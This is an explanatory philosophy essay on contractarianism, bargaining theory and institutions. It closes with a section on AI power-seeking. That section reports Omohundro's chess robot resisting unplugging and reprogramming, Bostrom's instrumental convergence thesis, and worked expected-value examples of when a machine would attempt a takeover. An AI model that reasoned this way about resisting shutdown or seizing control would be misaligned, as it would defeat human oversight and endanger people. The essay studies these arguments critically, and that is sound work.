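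For many practical purposes, it may not matter whether philosophers would call each act of keeping an agreement rational, because an agent that can really bind itself will keep its agreements either way. It matters more whether the agent can bind itself and whether it has any reason to. A person who became disposed to keep agreements before finding Gyges's ring of invisibility might stay that way afterwards, but someone who found the ring first would have much less reason to acquire the disposition.

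The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that by 2013 Gauthier no longer described the parties as maximisers, constrained or otherwise, but as rational cooperators who look for an efficient outcome. He presented this as a different account of rational action, not as an extra motive. The new account avoids Darwall's difficulty, but it redefines rational action without giving the Foole, who thinks acting rationally means serving his own good, a reason to keep the rules.

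### When the problem is mistrust

According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier also came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model of the Foole's challenge and turned to the assurance game, in which each player prefers cooperating to cheating if the other cooperates. Moehler reads Hobbes in a similar way.

We can turn the dilemma into an assurance game by reducing the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2. A player who expects the other to cooperate now does better to cooperate too, for 3 points instead of 2. A player who expects the other to defect still does better to defect, for 1 point instead of 0. It is rational to cooperate if the other player is at least 50 per cent likely to do so.

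A weak institution can do a great deal in the assurance game. Suppose a court catches one defector in ten and fines those it catches 5 points each, an average penalty of half a point per defector. This lowers the level of trust needed for cooperation from 50 per cent to 25. The same penalty would be too small to deter defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where an average penalty of 2 points is needed.

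Schaefer and Sohn think that Hobbes's state of nature contains some people who would gladly dominate others and some who would be content with a modest share. They criticise the assurance game for leaving out the first kind, and for not explaining why the second kind wouldn't talk to each other and agree to cooperate. In their own model, people care about how much they have compared with others, and nobody knows how much anyone else cares. The most suspicious people attack first to be safe, which gives slightly less suspicious people a reason to attack too, until everyone is at war. This can happen even if nobody enjoys conquest. So the same people may live in peace or at war, depending on what they expect of one another.

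### Stable injustice

Expectations matter even more in repeated games. Game theorists knew by the 1950s that repetition can sustain many different outcomes, and they called this result the folk theorem because nobody was sure who had proved it first. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting. The theorem implies that if the players care enough about the future, any feasible pattern that gives both of them more than 1 point a round on average can be an equilibrium.

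Mutual cooperation is one such pattern. In another, Column always cooperates, while Row cooperates in odd-numbered rounds and defects in even-numbered ones. Row averages 4 points a round and Column 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. Column can see that the arrangement is unfair, but defecting would leave him with 1 point a round, so he keeps cooperating. Row benefits from the arrangement and has no reason to give it up. A weight of 0.85 on the next round, relative to the current one, is enough to sustain the pattern.

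Retaliation can also enforce rules that benefit nobody. A village might shun anyone who eats with a member of a despised family, and also shun anyone who doesn't join in. Each villager might privately think the rule absurd and still obey it for fear of being shunned.

Schaefer and Sohn conclude that infinite repetition predicts neither war nor peace, so it cannot be the whole of Hobbes's argument. It cannot be a complete argument for justice either, because the retaliation that makes honesty advantageous will do the same for submission. Something else has to explain why people settle on one pattern and not another.

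### Who makes the enforcers obey?

Courts and police forces still face Kant's problem of the master who needs a master. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz argued that enforcers are also players who can break the rules, so a theory of institutions has to explain why they would follow them.

Binmore replies that Kant's chain of masters can form a loop, with people guarding one another. Three inspectors might each check the next, with the third checking the first, so that anyone who takes a bribe risks losing his job to a colleague's report. This can work even if none of them is unusually virtuous. But they could also agree to share the bribes and report nobody, which would be stable too.

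The same problem arises on a larger scale with constitutions. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the police to arrest the winner. An officer who obeys will lose 10 points if the coup fails, because the new government will prosecute her. An officer who refuses will lose 5 points if it succeeds. She does better to refuse if she thinks the chance of failure is more than one in three. But that chance depends mostly on the other officers, who are all making the same calculation. If each expects the rest to refuse, they all refuse, and a president who foresees this will not give the order. The same officers, with the same interests and under the same constitution, will carry out the coup if each expects the rest to obey.

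The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that constitutions limit rulers by helping citizens coordinate their resistance. Citizens disagree about many things, so without a public standard they may not agree on when a ruler has gone too far. A constitution can provide that standard, for example by setting a four-year presidential term. Everyone can see whether a president has stayed past the end of the term, and everyone knows that everyone else can see it, so people who agree about little else can resist at the same moment. Such a constitution is self-enforcing, meaning it lasts because those who could break it expect others to resist.

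A ruler can defeat this by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with another. The second group then has a reason to stand aside, as Kant's sixty devils would if they were robbing the other forty. Weingast thought citizens could prevent this only if each group was willing to defend the others' rights, which they might do out of self-interest if they expected the same in return. A group whose help nobody needs could not expect others to defend it for that reason.

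Even an autocrat may want some limits on his power. Roger Myerson, an economist who has built on Hurwicz's work, argued in 2008 that captains will fight for a leader only if they expect him to reward them after the victory, when he needs them less. The leader can make this promise believable if the captains meet regularly at his court and would all desert him if he cheated any one of them, so he benefits from letting them meet. This gives a selfish ruler a reason to keep his word that Kant did not consider. But it protects only the captains, who may be living off the peasants, and a ruler who could win battles without captains would not have to make the promise.

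## Are the terms that rational agents accept fair?

Myerson's captains can bargain with their leader because he needs them, while the peasants cannot. Bargaining theory makes this kind of observation precise. What each party can expect from an agreement depends heavily on what each would have without one.

### Splitting the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can benefit from cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. What each gets if bargaining fails is the disagreement point. Nash did not model the haggling itself. Instead he set out conditions that an agreement between such people should meet:

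- No other available agreement would be better for both of them.
- If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Removing options they would not have chosen makes no difference.
- The units used to measure each person's preferences make no difference.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. Under that rule, the parties choose the agreement that gives the largest product of their gains over the disagreement point.

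Suppose Ada and Ben can earn £100 by working together, and each values every pound equally. Without an agreement, Ada would have £*a* and Ben would have £*b*. If Ada gets £*x* and Ben gets the rest, Nash's bargaining rule chooses the *x* that maximises the product of their gains, (*x* − *a*)(100 − *x* − *b*). The gains have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal, which makes Ada's share £(100 + *a* − *b*)/2.

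| Ada without agreement | Ben without agreement | Ada's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | −20 | 80 | 20 |

Ada's share rises from £50 to £70 if she could earn £40 alone. It rises to £80 if she could also burn down Ben's shed, which is worth £20, and he believes she would do it. Burning the shed would earn her nothing, and she contributes no more to their joint work than before, so she gets the extra £10 only because she could hurt him.

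Nash's paper excluded such threats by assuming that neither party could affect the other without consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also from 1950, he extended the theory to a more general class of games, in which threats can matter.

Need also weakens a bargainer. Suppose both would have nothing without an agreement, but Ben is so poor that the first few pounds matter far more to him than the last few. If his utility is the square root of his money, Nash's rule gives him £33 and Ada £67. Most people would think it fair to favour Ben here, or at least not to penalise him.

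The rule never compares one person's utility with another's, so it is not meant to make people benefit equally. In one of Nash's examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Multiplying all Jack's numbers by ten would turn his 5 into 50, but the same swap would still have the largest product of gains, so the numbers can't show which of them did better.

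### The trumpeter and the pianist

The philosopher Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, tried to use bargaining theory to settle a moral dispute. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet in adjoining flats, and each can hear the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their payoffs for an evening, with Luke's first:

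| | Matthew silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke silent | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| Luke plays | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

In Braithwaite's example, two musicians, Luke and Matthew, each most want to play alone. If they can't agree, both play, which is the worst outcome for Luke. Matthew prefers both playing to neither playing, so he has less to fear from a failure to agree and can press for better terms. Philosophers call this a threat advantage. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 on which Luke plays.

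To get this result, Braithwaite needed a common unit for the two musicians' preferences, and he based it on the geometry of a parabola. In his review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Suppes (1958) admired the attempt but doubted that the musicians would accept an arbitrator's advice on geometrical grounds.

Other rules divide the evenings differently. With these payoffs, Nash's rule gives Luke only 1 evening in 14, or about 3 in 43. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also picks out a single solution. That solution gives each party the same fraction of the most he could gain, so Luke gets 4 evenings in 11, or about 16 in 43.

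Choosing between these rules partly means choosing between ideas of fairness. Suppose two business partners can get 75 each, or either can take 100 and leave the other nothing, and they can toss coins between these options. A new machine then lets the first partner get 100 while the second gets 70. Nash's rule selects that outcome, so the second partner's share falls from 75 to 70 even though the machine only added options. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each partner about 77, but it violates Nash's condition about removing unchosen options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution is clearly best, and that choosing one is a normative judgment about which conditions matter.

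Rawls objects that Braithwaite's method lacks a morally acceptable starting point. He changes Matthew into a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke into a violinist who plays sonatas. The drummer already gets everything he wants without an agreement, so Braithwaite's method lets him play whenever he likes. Rawls says something has clearly gone wrong. He observes that trial by combat also settles competing claims, but people adopt principles of justice precisely to avoid appeals to force and cunning. He concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

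Rawls's objection covers more than threats of violence. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls counts political power, wealth and native endowments as sources of threat advantage. Ada might be able to earn £40 alone only because she inherited a workshop. She would not know this behind the veil of ignorance, so it could not influence the basic rules of her society.

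### Can fair shares evolve?

Equal division can arise without anyone aiming at justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which members of a population meet at random in pairs to divide a good. Each member always demands the same share, either a third, a half or two thirds, and both get nothing if their demands exceed the whole. Strategies that do better than average become more common.

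Suppose a sixth of the players start by demanding a third of the total, a third demand half, and the remaining half demand two thirds. The greedy players, who demand two thirds, succeed only against those who demand a third, so they average 1/9. Those who demand half average 1/4, and those who demand a third always get it. The greedy strategy therefore dies out. Once fewer than a third of the players are greedy, demanding half becomes better than demanding a third, and eventually everyone demands half. Most starting mixtures lead to this result, and more do so if players are somewhat more likely to meet others who make the same demand.

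This helps explain why equal shares seem natural. But Skyrms's players are interchangeable, and none can do better by walking away. When people can tell which group others belong to, an unequal custom can be as stable as an equal one, as in O'Connor's example of the blues and oranges.

### Gauthier's repair

Gauthier wanted terms that fully informed, self-interested people could accept and that would still be fair. His constrained maximisers keep an agreement only if its terms are roughly of this kind. In his account of the bargain, he starts from an initial position, works out the most each party could claim, and asks how much each should concede.

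Gauthier measures a concession as a fraction of what the party had hoped to gain. Suppose Ada and Ben can earn £100 together, while alone Ada can earn £40 and Ben nothing. The most Ada can claim is £100 and the most Ben can claim is £60, so each hopes to gain £60. If they settle on £70 for Ada and £30 for Ben, each gives up £30, or half of the hoped-for gain. Any other division would make one of them give up more than half. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the agreement that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible.

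For two people, this amounts to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. It gives the poor version of Ben about £38, slightly more than the £33 he gets under Nash's rule. But it doesn't stop Ada from benefiting from the danger to the shed. Ben would pay up to £20 to save it, so Ada can claim £120. If she concedes £40, half of the £80 she hoped to gain, she still ends up with £80.

Gauthier therefore adds the Lockean proviso, named after John Locke. It forbids people to improve their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. Ada may no longer count her ability to burn the shed, so the terms return to £70 and £30. The proviso also applies to past gains. If £25 of the £40 she could earn alone came from tools she had stolen from Ben, the bargain would have to start from £15 for her and £25 for him. She would then get £45 and he £55.

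The proviso needs a clear account of what counts as making someone worse off. Luke and Matthew each suffer from the other's playing, so it is hard to apply the proviso to them without first deciding whether either is entitled to quiet. In *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification*, Fishkin (1988) also claims to find a loophole. He imagines two people who take turns giving dinner parties at which the other can extort money from an unsuspecting third guest. The loophole seems to depend on separating the person who does the harm from the person who profits by it.

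Even without such problems, the proviso gives Ben no claim on advantages that Ada acquired innocently. He has to settle for £30 because he would otherwise have nothing, and Gauthier allows her to benefit from that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is only a small difference between being forced into a bad agreement by violence and being persuaded to accept it by the threat of poverty.

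### Is the proviso a moral premise?

Gauthier meant to derive morality from an agreement between rational people. But if the agreement is fair only because his proviso first rules out gains from harming others, he seems to have assumed an important part of morality before the bargaining begins. Without the proviso, the parties may divide things according to how well each can threaten the others.

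His defenders answer that an agreement must satisfy the proviso to be stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians of this kind think that people will not reliably keep terms they accepted under coercion, so anyone who wants lasting cooperation has a self-interested reason to start from a fair position. Others argue that rationality itself requires treating the parties symmetrically. John Thrasher objected in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive assumption that contractarians are not entitled to make, and Johanna Thoma defended its use the following year.

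The answer about stability works where coercion is expensive. Suppose Ada can keep her £80 only by paying men to intimidate Ben. If they cost £15, she ends up with £65 and would do better to dismiss them and accept £70. If they cost £5, she ends up with £75 and does better to keep them. Self-interest therefore supports the proviso only when threats cost more than they bring in, whereas a moral ban on threats would also apply to cheap ones.

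The poor and the weak also have little to offer others or to threaten them with. According to the encyclopedia, a contract for mutual advantage may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals, because the other parties gain nothing by including them. The proviso might protect them from some kinds of exploitation, but it would not give them a share of what others produce.

### What the numbers leave out

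In *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986), the economist John Roemer objected to using bargaining theory for questions of justice. He later argued in *Theories of Distributive Justice* that standard applications of the theory leave out information about the available resources and people's preferences. The theory uses only the utility each party would get from each agreement. If two villages sharing out medicine faced the same utilities as two collectors sharing out stamps, it would give the same division in both cases.

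Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, reports and agrees with Roemer's conclusion that principles of justice must take into account which goods people are dividing. He thinks people with different tastes can recognise shared interests in things such as food, education and the chance to practise a religion, and can judge a distribution by how well it serves those interests. A fair society would protect everyone's freedom of worship, for example, but it would be odd to compensate people for having a religion that made them feel guilty.

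A theorist could add the missing information, but could then prove much less. In *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990), Roemer found that Nash's conditions hardly restrict the outcome once the theory describes actual goods. Part of Nash's proof compares a bargain with an imaginary, symmetrical one. Such comparisons show much less if medicine and stamps may call for different treatment even when the utilities match.

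Preferences can also reflect injustice. Susan Dimock argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who care about others can be exploited when they bargain. A woman raised to put her husband's welfare first may readily agree to do all the housework, and bargaining theory would treat her willingness like any other preference.

### Efficient markets and unjust holdings

In a large market, few people haggle over the terms of their cooperation. They buy and sell at prices that none of them can control alone. Under the first welfare theorem of economics, the result is efficient if every good that matters to people, including clean air, has a market and a price. Everyone must also take prices as given, know what they are buying and always want a little more of something.

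After trading, no other distribution of the same goods would make one person better off and nobody worse off. If one did, that person's new goods would have to cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods would have to cost at least as much as they spent, or they could have done better for their money. The new distribution would then cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because it contains the same goods at the same prices.

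This argument does not depend on how people came by what they own. Suppose an island has 100 tons of grain and 100 tons of fish, and everyone spends half their wealth on each. The landowners hold all the grain and 80 tons of the fish, while the fishermen hold the other 20 tons. A ton of grain then trades for a ton of fish, so the fishermen sell half their fish and end up with 10 tons of each food, while the landowners end up with 90 tons of each. This outcome is efficient even if the landowners stole their 80 tons of fish from the fishermen. Without the theft, each group would have ended up with 50 tons of each food, which is also efficient.

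Thomson (1980) observes in *Equity in Exchange Economies* that if the initial holdings favour some people, even equitable trade will generally lead to results that reflect that advantage. Rawls makes a similar point about market equilibrium, which comes from agreements "freely struck between willing traders" but whose justice depends on the background circumstances.

### Contracts for selfish players

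An institution can help when markets and private bargains fail, as the court did in the prisoner's dilemma, but nobody asked the players whether they wanted a court. In *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, Davoust and Rovatsos (2020) ask what self-interested agents, including software acting for its owners, could achieve if they could adopt new rules only when all of them preferred those rules to the old ones.

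They define a social contract as a change to the payoffs of a game that meets three conditions. The agents' choices in the new game must lead to an outcome as good, by a chosen moral standard, as the best one in the original game. The contract may redistribute the payoffs but may not increase their total. Every agent must expect to do at least as well as before.

They prove that such a contract exists for every game if the moral standard is total welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players would otherwise defect and get 1 each, while mutual cooperation produces 6 in total. The contract guarantees each player the original 1 and divides the surplus of 4 equally, so cooperation gives them 3 each. If only one of them defects, the contract splits the total of 5 into 2.5 each. Mutual defection still gives them 1 each, so each player now does better by cooperating,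 whatever the other does.

In some games, the same construction makes the best outcome only one of several equilibria, and the agents could settle on a worse one. Heavy fines for any choice that isn't part of the best outcome would solve this. The definition allows such fines because a contract may destroy payoffs but not create them.

The proof makes strong assumptions. Agents must be able to transfer payoffs, as they can with money, and must know one another's payoffs. They must also know in advance how everyone would play the original game, because otherwise they might all overestimate what they would get without the contract and refuse to sign. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs. Something must also enforce it, and Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that for software agents this could be a purely technical mechanism.

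The guarantee fails for any moral standard that sometimes ranks an outcome with less total welfare above one with more, because for every such standard there are games in which no contract meets the conditions. Suppose Ada alone decides whether she gets 90 and Ben gets 10, or both get 40, and the standard is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The standard ranks 40 each higher, but without a contract Ada will choose 90 for herself. She will therefore only accept a contract that gives her at least 90, and since there is at most 100 to share, Ben cannot get more than 10.

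If the selfish outcome is wasteful, a contract can usually improve on it, because the agents can use the surplus to help whoever is worst off. But the improvement may be tiny. If Ada can also choose an outcome that gives her 91 and Ben 8, she will choose it. A contract could then raise Ben's payoff from 8 to 9, far below the 40 that the standard recommends.

A government that could tax Ada without her consent could do much more for Ben. But the contract has to be voluntary, so anyone can veto terms that would leave them worse off than having no contract. Slave owners, for example, would have to receive at least as much under a contract abolishing slavery as they had from their slaves.

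This counts heavily against the claim that rational agents will agree on fair terms. They have good reason to agree on terms that waste nothing, but how fair those terms are depends on what each could get without the others' consent. Agents who expect to bargain therefore have a reason to strengthen their positions first. In the original example, Ada's share rises by 50 pence for every pound she adds to what she could earn alone, and by the same amount for every pound of damage she becomes able to do to Ben.

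## Does almost every goal give an agent reason to seek power?

Ada had a reason to strengthen her position before bargaining with Ben, whatever she planned to do with the money. Bostrom thinks almost any capable agent has a similar reason, and that an agent strong enough to take what it wanted might not need to bargain. An earlier version of his argument was about a chess-playing robot.

### Omohundro's chess robot

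The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that if the person is likely to keep trying, the robot has a reason to stop them permanently, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. Money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to rob banks. It would resist being reprogrammed to play draughts as well, since it would then play less chess. Omohundro says it would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated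 on chess."

The argument assumes that the robot pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro thinks advanced systems would come to do so because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip. A system that could improve itself would have a reason to remove such preferences before anyone exploited them.

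Omohundro does not think the drives make disaster inevitable. He says that laws usually keep sociopaths from causing harm, though he cites estimates that they make up 4 per cent of the population but more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. He recommends giving machines cooperative goals and creating a legal system for them. He suggests that a criminal machine might agree to add respect for the law to its goals to avoid prison. Kant's devils could not change their own goals in this way. But the machine would have a reason to accept such a deal only if someone could imprison it.

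### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom presents a similar argument as two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It depends on his narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way, except that he never cares about suffering on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that such a man could still be an excellent planner.

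The same reply works against Kant and Korsgaard, since a machine might lack whatever full rationality requires and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. The thesis is only that such machines are possible. Bostrom adds that it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi than one with human values.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers five intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's current final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He allows for exceptions. For example, an agent that nobody trusts might miss out on profitable deals, so it could have a reason to adopt a final goal of keeping its commitments and let others verify the change. It would then resemble Gauthier's constrained maximisers. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental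 Convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

People often stop accumulating resources when getting more is not worth the effort. Bostrom expects the effort to shrink as technology improves. An agent that could build a self-replicating spacecraft might gather resources from much of the universe by launching just one. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use those resources to defend the planet or to work out how best to run it. He concedes that agents without such technology, or with rivals of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile.

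A numerical example illustrates his warning about cooperation. Suppose a machine gets 100 units of whatever it values by cooperating with people, 1,000 by taking over, and nothing if it tries to take over and fails. With a 5 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 50 units on average, so the machine cooperates. With a 15 per cent chance, an attempt is worth 150, so it attacks. Its goal is the same in both cases, so people could infer little from years of good behaviour while it was weak about what it would do once it was stronger. Rawls's truce between religious groups breaks down in the same way when one group becomes strong enough.

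### What does it take to promote a goal?

Sharadin sets out Bostrom's argument as two premises and a conclusion, about agents far more capable than any human:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to try to get extreme amounts of physical resources if, and only if, trying to get them promotes one of its goals.
2. Trying to get such resources promotes nearly any goal that a superintelligent agent might have.
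3. So a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to try to get such resources, nearly whatever its goals are.

Sharadin accepts the first premise and agrees that the conclusion would be worrying, since an agent that took so much might leave too little for people. But he rejects the second premise, and his objection depends on what it means to promote a goal.

An act seems to promote a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but philosophers have struggled to say what the act should be compared with. Sharadin gives the example of Artie, who wants a job at Princeton. Artie will get it if he emails either the head of department or the dean, but not if he emails the president. If he doesn't email the head of department, he will email the dean. If we compare each act with what would happen if Artie didn't do it, emailing the head of department does nothing to promote his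 goal, because he would otherwise have got the job by emailing the dean. That result is absurd, because emailing the head of department guarantees him the job.

Other baselines fail too. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even when keeping quiet is the only way to get the job. If the baseline is the agent's chance of success just before acting, a useful act can seem harmful. Suppose an academic has a 91 per cent chance of tenure because she will almost certainly publish regularly. Publishing only occasionally would give her a 75 per cent chance, so it would count as working against her goal, even though she would have almost no chance if she never published.

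Sharadin's solution, developed with Finnur Dellsén, is to drop the fixed baseline and always compare two acts. Emailing the head of department promotes Artie's goal compared with emailing the president, but not compared with emailing the dean.

Instrumental reasons then become comparative as well, so a claim about them can sound alarming but be harmless. Sharadin imagines someone arguing that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, because doing so would serve almost any goal he might have better than eating poison would. The conclusion is true, but it gives nobody a reason to avoid Brett unless he is likely to have nothing else to eat.

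### Extreme, moderate or no resources

Bostrom's second premise now needs an alternative to compare with acquiring extreme resources. If the alternative is acquiring none, Sharadin thinks the premise is very plausible, since hardly any goal is easier to achieve with nothing. But preferring extreme resources to none is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between the two. If the alternative is a moderate amount, a preference for extreme resources would be dangerous in many more situations, but Sharadin denies that almost every goal supports it. Someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as easily with one dollar as with a million, and a vast fortune would hinder someone who wants to be middle-class.

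People could therefore remove the danger in many cases by ensuring that moderate resources were always available. Sharadin suggests a universal basic income for every agent, human or artificial. He offers this as an objection to Bostrom, not as a safety policy. If a basic income could remove the danger, then Bostrom is wrong that the danger arises in a wide range of situations and for almost any goal.

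He also considers a rival account of promotion, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better, whether or not success becomes more likely. Suppose Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach. Each grain she counts brings the world closer to what she wants, but becoming rich does not, because her goal doesn't involve wealth. On this account, acquiring extreme resources promotes only goals that involve having such resources.

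Sharadin's conclusion follows, but the account seems too narrow to predict what agents will do. Sia doesn't count any sand by buying a notebook either, yet she plainly has a reason to buy one if she needs it to keep track. Sharadin notes that defenders of the account usually combine it with one based on probability. On the combined account, buying the notebook promotes her goal, but acquiring a fortune might promote it too.

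### How strong is the reason?

The gum example is open to doubt, because extra money could help the shopper if the price has gone up or the shopper loses the dollar. If moderate resources give an agent a 0.99 chance of achieving its goal and extreme resources give it a 0.999 chance, the extra resources do help, and on Sharadin's definition any increase in probability counts, however small.

Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are really 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check helps less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. So even many modest goals may be better served by extreme resources than by moderate ones, although the goal of being middle-class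 is not.

But having resources is different from pursuing them. Sharadin says he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in more devastating ways. It can also delay the original goal. For example, someone who tried to make a million dollars before buying gum would probably not finish before the shop closed.

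Suppose an agent that tries to seize extreme resources and fails has no chance of achieving its goal. If its chance of seizing them is *s*, its overall chance of achieving the goal is 0.999 × *s*. With moderate resources, its chance would have been 0.99, so the attempt improves its chance only if *s* is greater than about 0.991.

If moderate resources were not available, and the agent had a 0.2 chance of achieving its goal with nothing, it would have a reason to attempt a seizure once its chance of winning was just over 20 per cent. A guaranteed income therefore raises the required chance of winning from about 20 per cent to about 99. This is a more impressive result for institutions than Sharadin claims, because the income deters the agent by giving it something to lose, and nobody has to punish it.

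In a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?*, Sharadin argues that even if dangerous convergent reasons exist, they are probably very weak. The example supports him, since seizing everything would improve the agent's chance of success by less than one percentage point. For most people, such a small advantage would not outweigh the trouble and risk, let alone the harm to others.

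But a weak reason can still decide what an agent does if the agent has no reason against acting on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply to Sharadin that a sufficiently superior agent would find it easy to disempower humanity, and so would give up little by doing so. If the agent in the example were 99.99 per cent sure of winning, an attempt would raise its chance of achieving its goal from 0.99 to 0.9989. An agent that cared only about its 32 paperclips would then try to take over the world for that small gain. The weakness of the reason protects people only while a takeover is difficult or risky for the agent, or would damage something else it cares about.

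They also answer the objection that an agent would usually find more direct ways to achieve its goal than seeking power. People need water to stay alive, but they look after their health in other ways too. Similarly, an agent that could do many things at once might pursue its goal directly while also accumulating power. This is plausible if gaining power takes little effort, but an agent with limited time or attention would have to choose between the two.

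### Goals without an upper limit

Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many decimals of pi as possible, can never be completed. Sharadin grants that extreme resources would generally be more useful than moderate ones for such goals, but he doubts that the same is usually true of trying to get them. He also says that Bostrom would have to show that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have are open-ended, which Bostrom has not done.

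Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers have strong incentives to build AI systems with open-ended goals. They contrast "maximize pleasure", which is open-ended, with "have fun tonight", which is not. A company might prefer a trading program that keeps making money to one that stops at a fixed sum. This may well be right, but the argument now depends on which goals developers are likely to produce, whereas Bostrom wanted to predict what an agent would do while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

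How dangerous an open-ended goal is also depends on how much the agent values each further gain. Suppose a machine can calculate 10 billion decimals of pi with moderate resources and 10 trillion if it seizes extreme ones, but will have nothing if it tries and fails. The table compares two such machines with the agent that wants gum:

| What the agent values | Value with moderate resources | Value with extreme resources | Chance of winning it needs |
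|---|---|---|---|
| One stick of gum | 0.99 | 0.999 | 99.1% |
| Decimals of pi, with each one worth the same | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Decimals of pi, with each tenfold increase worth the same | 10 | 13 | 77% |

Both machines always prefer more decimals, but the first would risk everything if its chance of winning were slightly better than one in a thousand, while the second would do so only if the odds were better than three to one in its favour. So a moderate income would restrain the second machine quite a lot but the first only a little.

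*Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a version of the argument that does not require most goals to be open-ended. It describes a superintelligence that cares about a hundred, or perhaps ten million, strange things. If even one of them can never be fully satisfied, the machine can always use more resources. Suppose it has a hundred unrelated goals, each with a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended. The chance that at least one is open-ended is then more than 99 per cent.

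The same arithmetic can also support the optimists. If each of the machine's hundred goals has a 5 per cent chance of being one that a takeover would damage, the machine almost certainly has at least one such goal. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this by assuming that none of the machine's goals would be best served by people being happy, alive and free. If some were, the machine's behaviour would depend on how much weight it gave each goal.

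### From useful to pursued

Thorstad thinks arguments about power-seeking often move too quickly between three claims. The weakest is that power would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue enough power to permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, but the warnings about extinction depend on the third.

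Someone can value money without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad, for example, would not rob a bank. He adds that most people pursue money to some degree, far fewer do so at great expense to others, and hardly any seek control over all of humanity. People would probably fail if they sought such control, but most also find the prospect unappealing.

Bostrom thinks almost any agent has reason to seek survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that survival may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. So even if survival helps with nearly every goal on its own, it may not serve an agent's goals taken together. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals.

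In the earlier example, a machine could gain 900 units by taking over. If it also cared about people, and counted their disempowerment as a loss of 2,000 units, it would not take over even if it was sure to succeed. But it might still take over if it found a way to gain 10,000 units by doing so. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for cases where an agent values some goal so much that feasible progress on it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Rawls refused to let a society trade basic liberties for higher incomes. A machine that treated human freedom in the same way would not have this problem, but someone would have to build it to do so.

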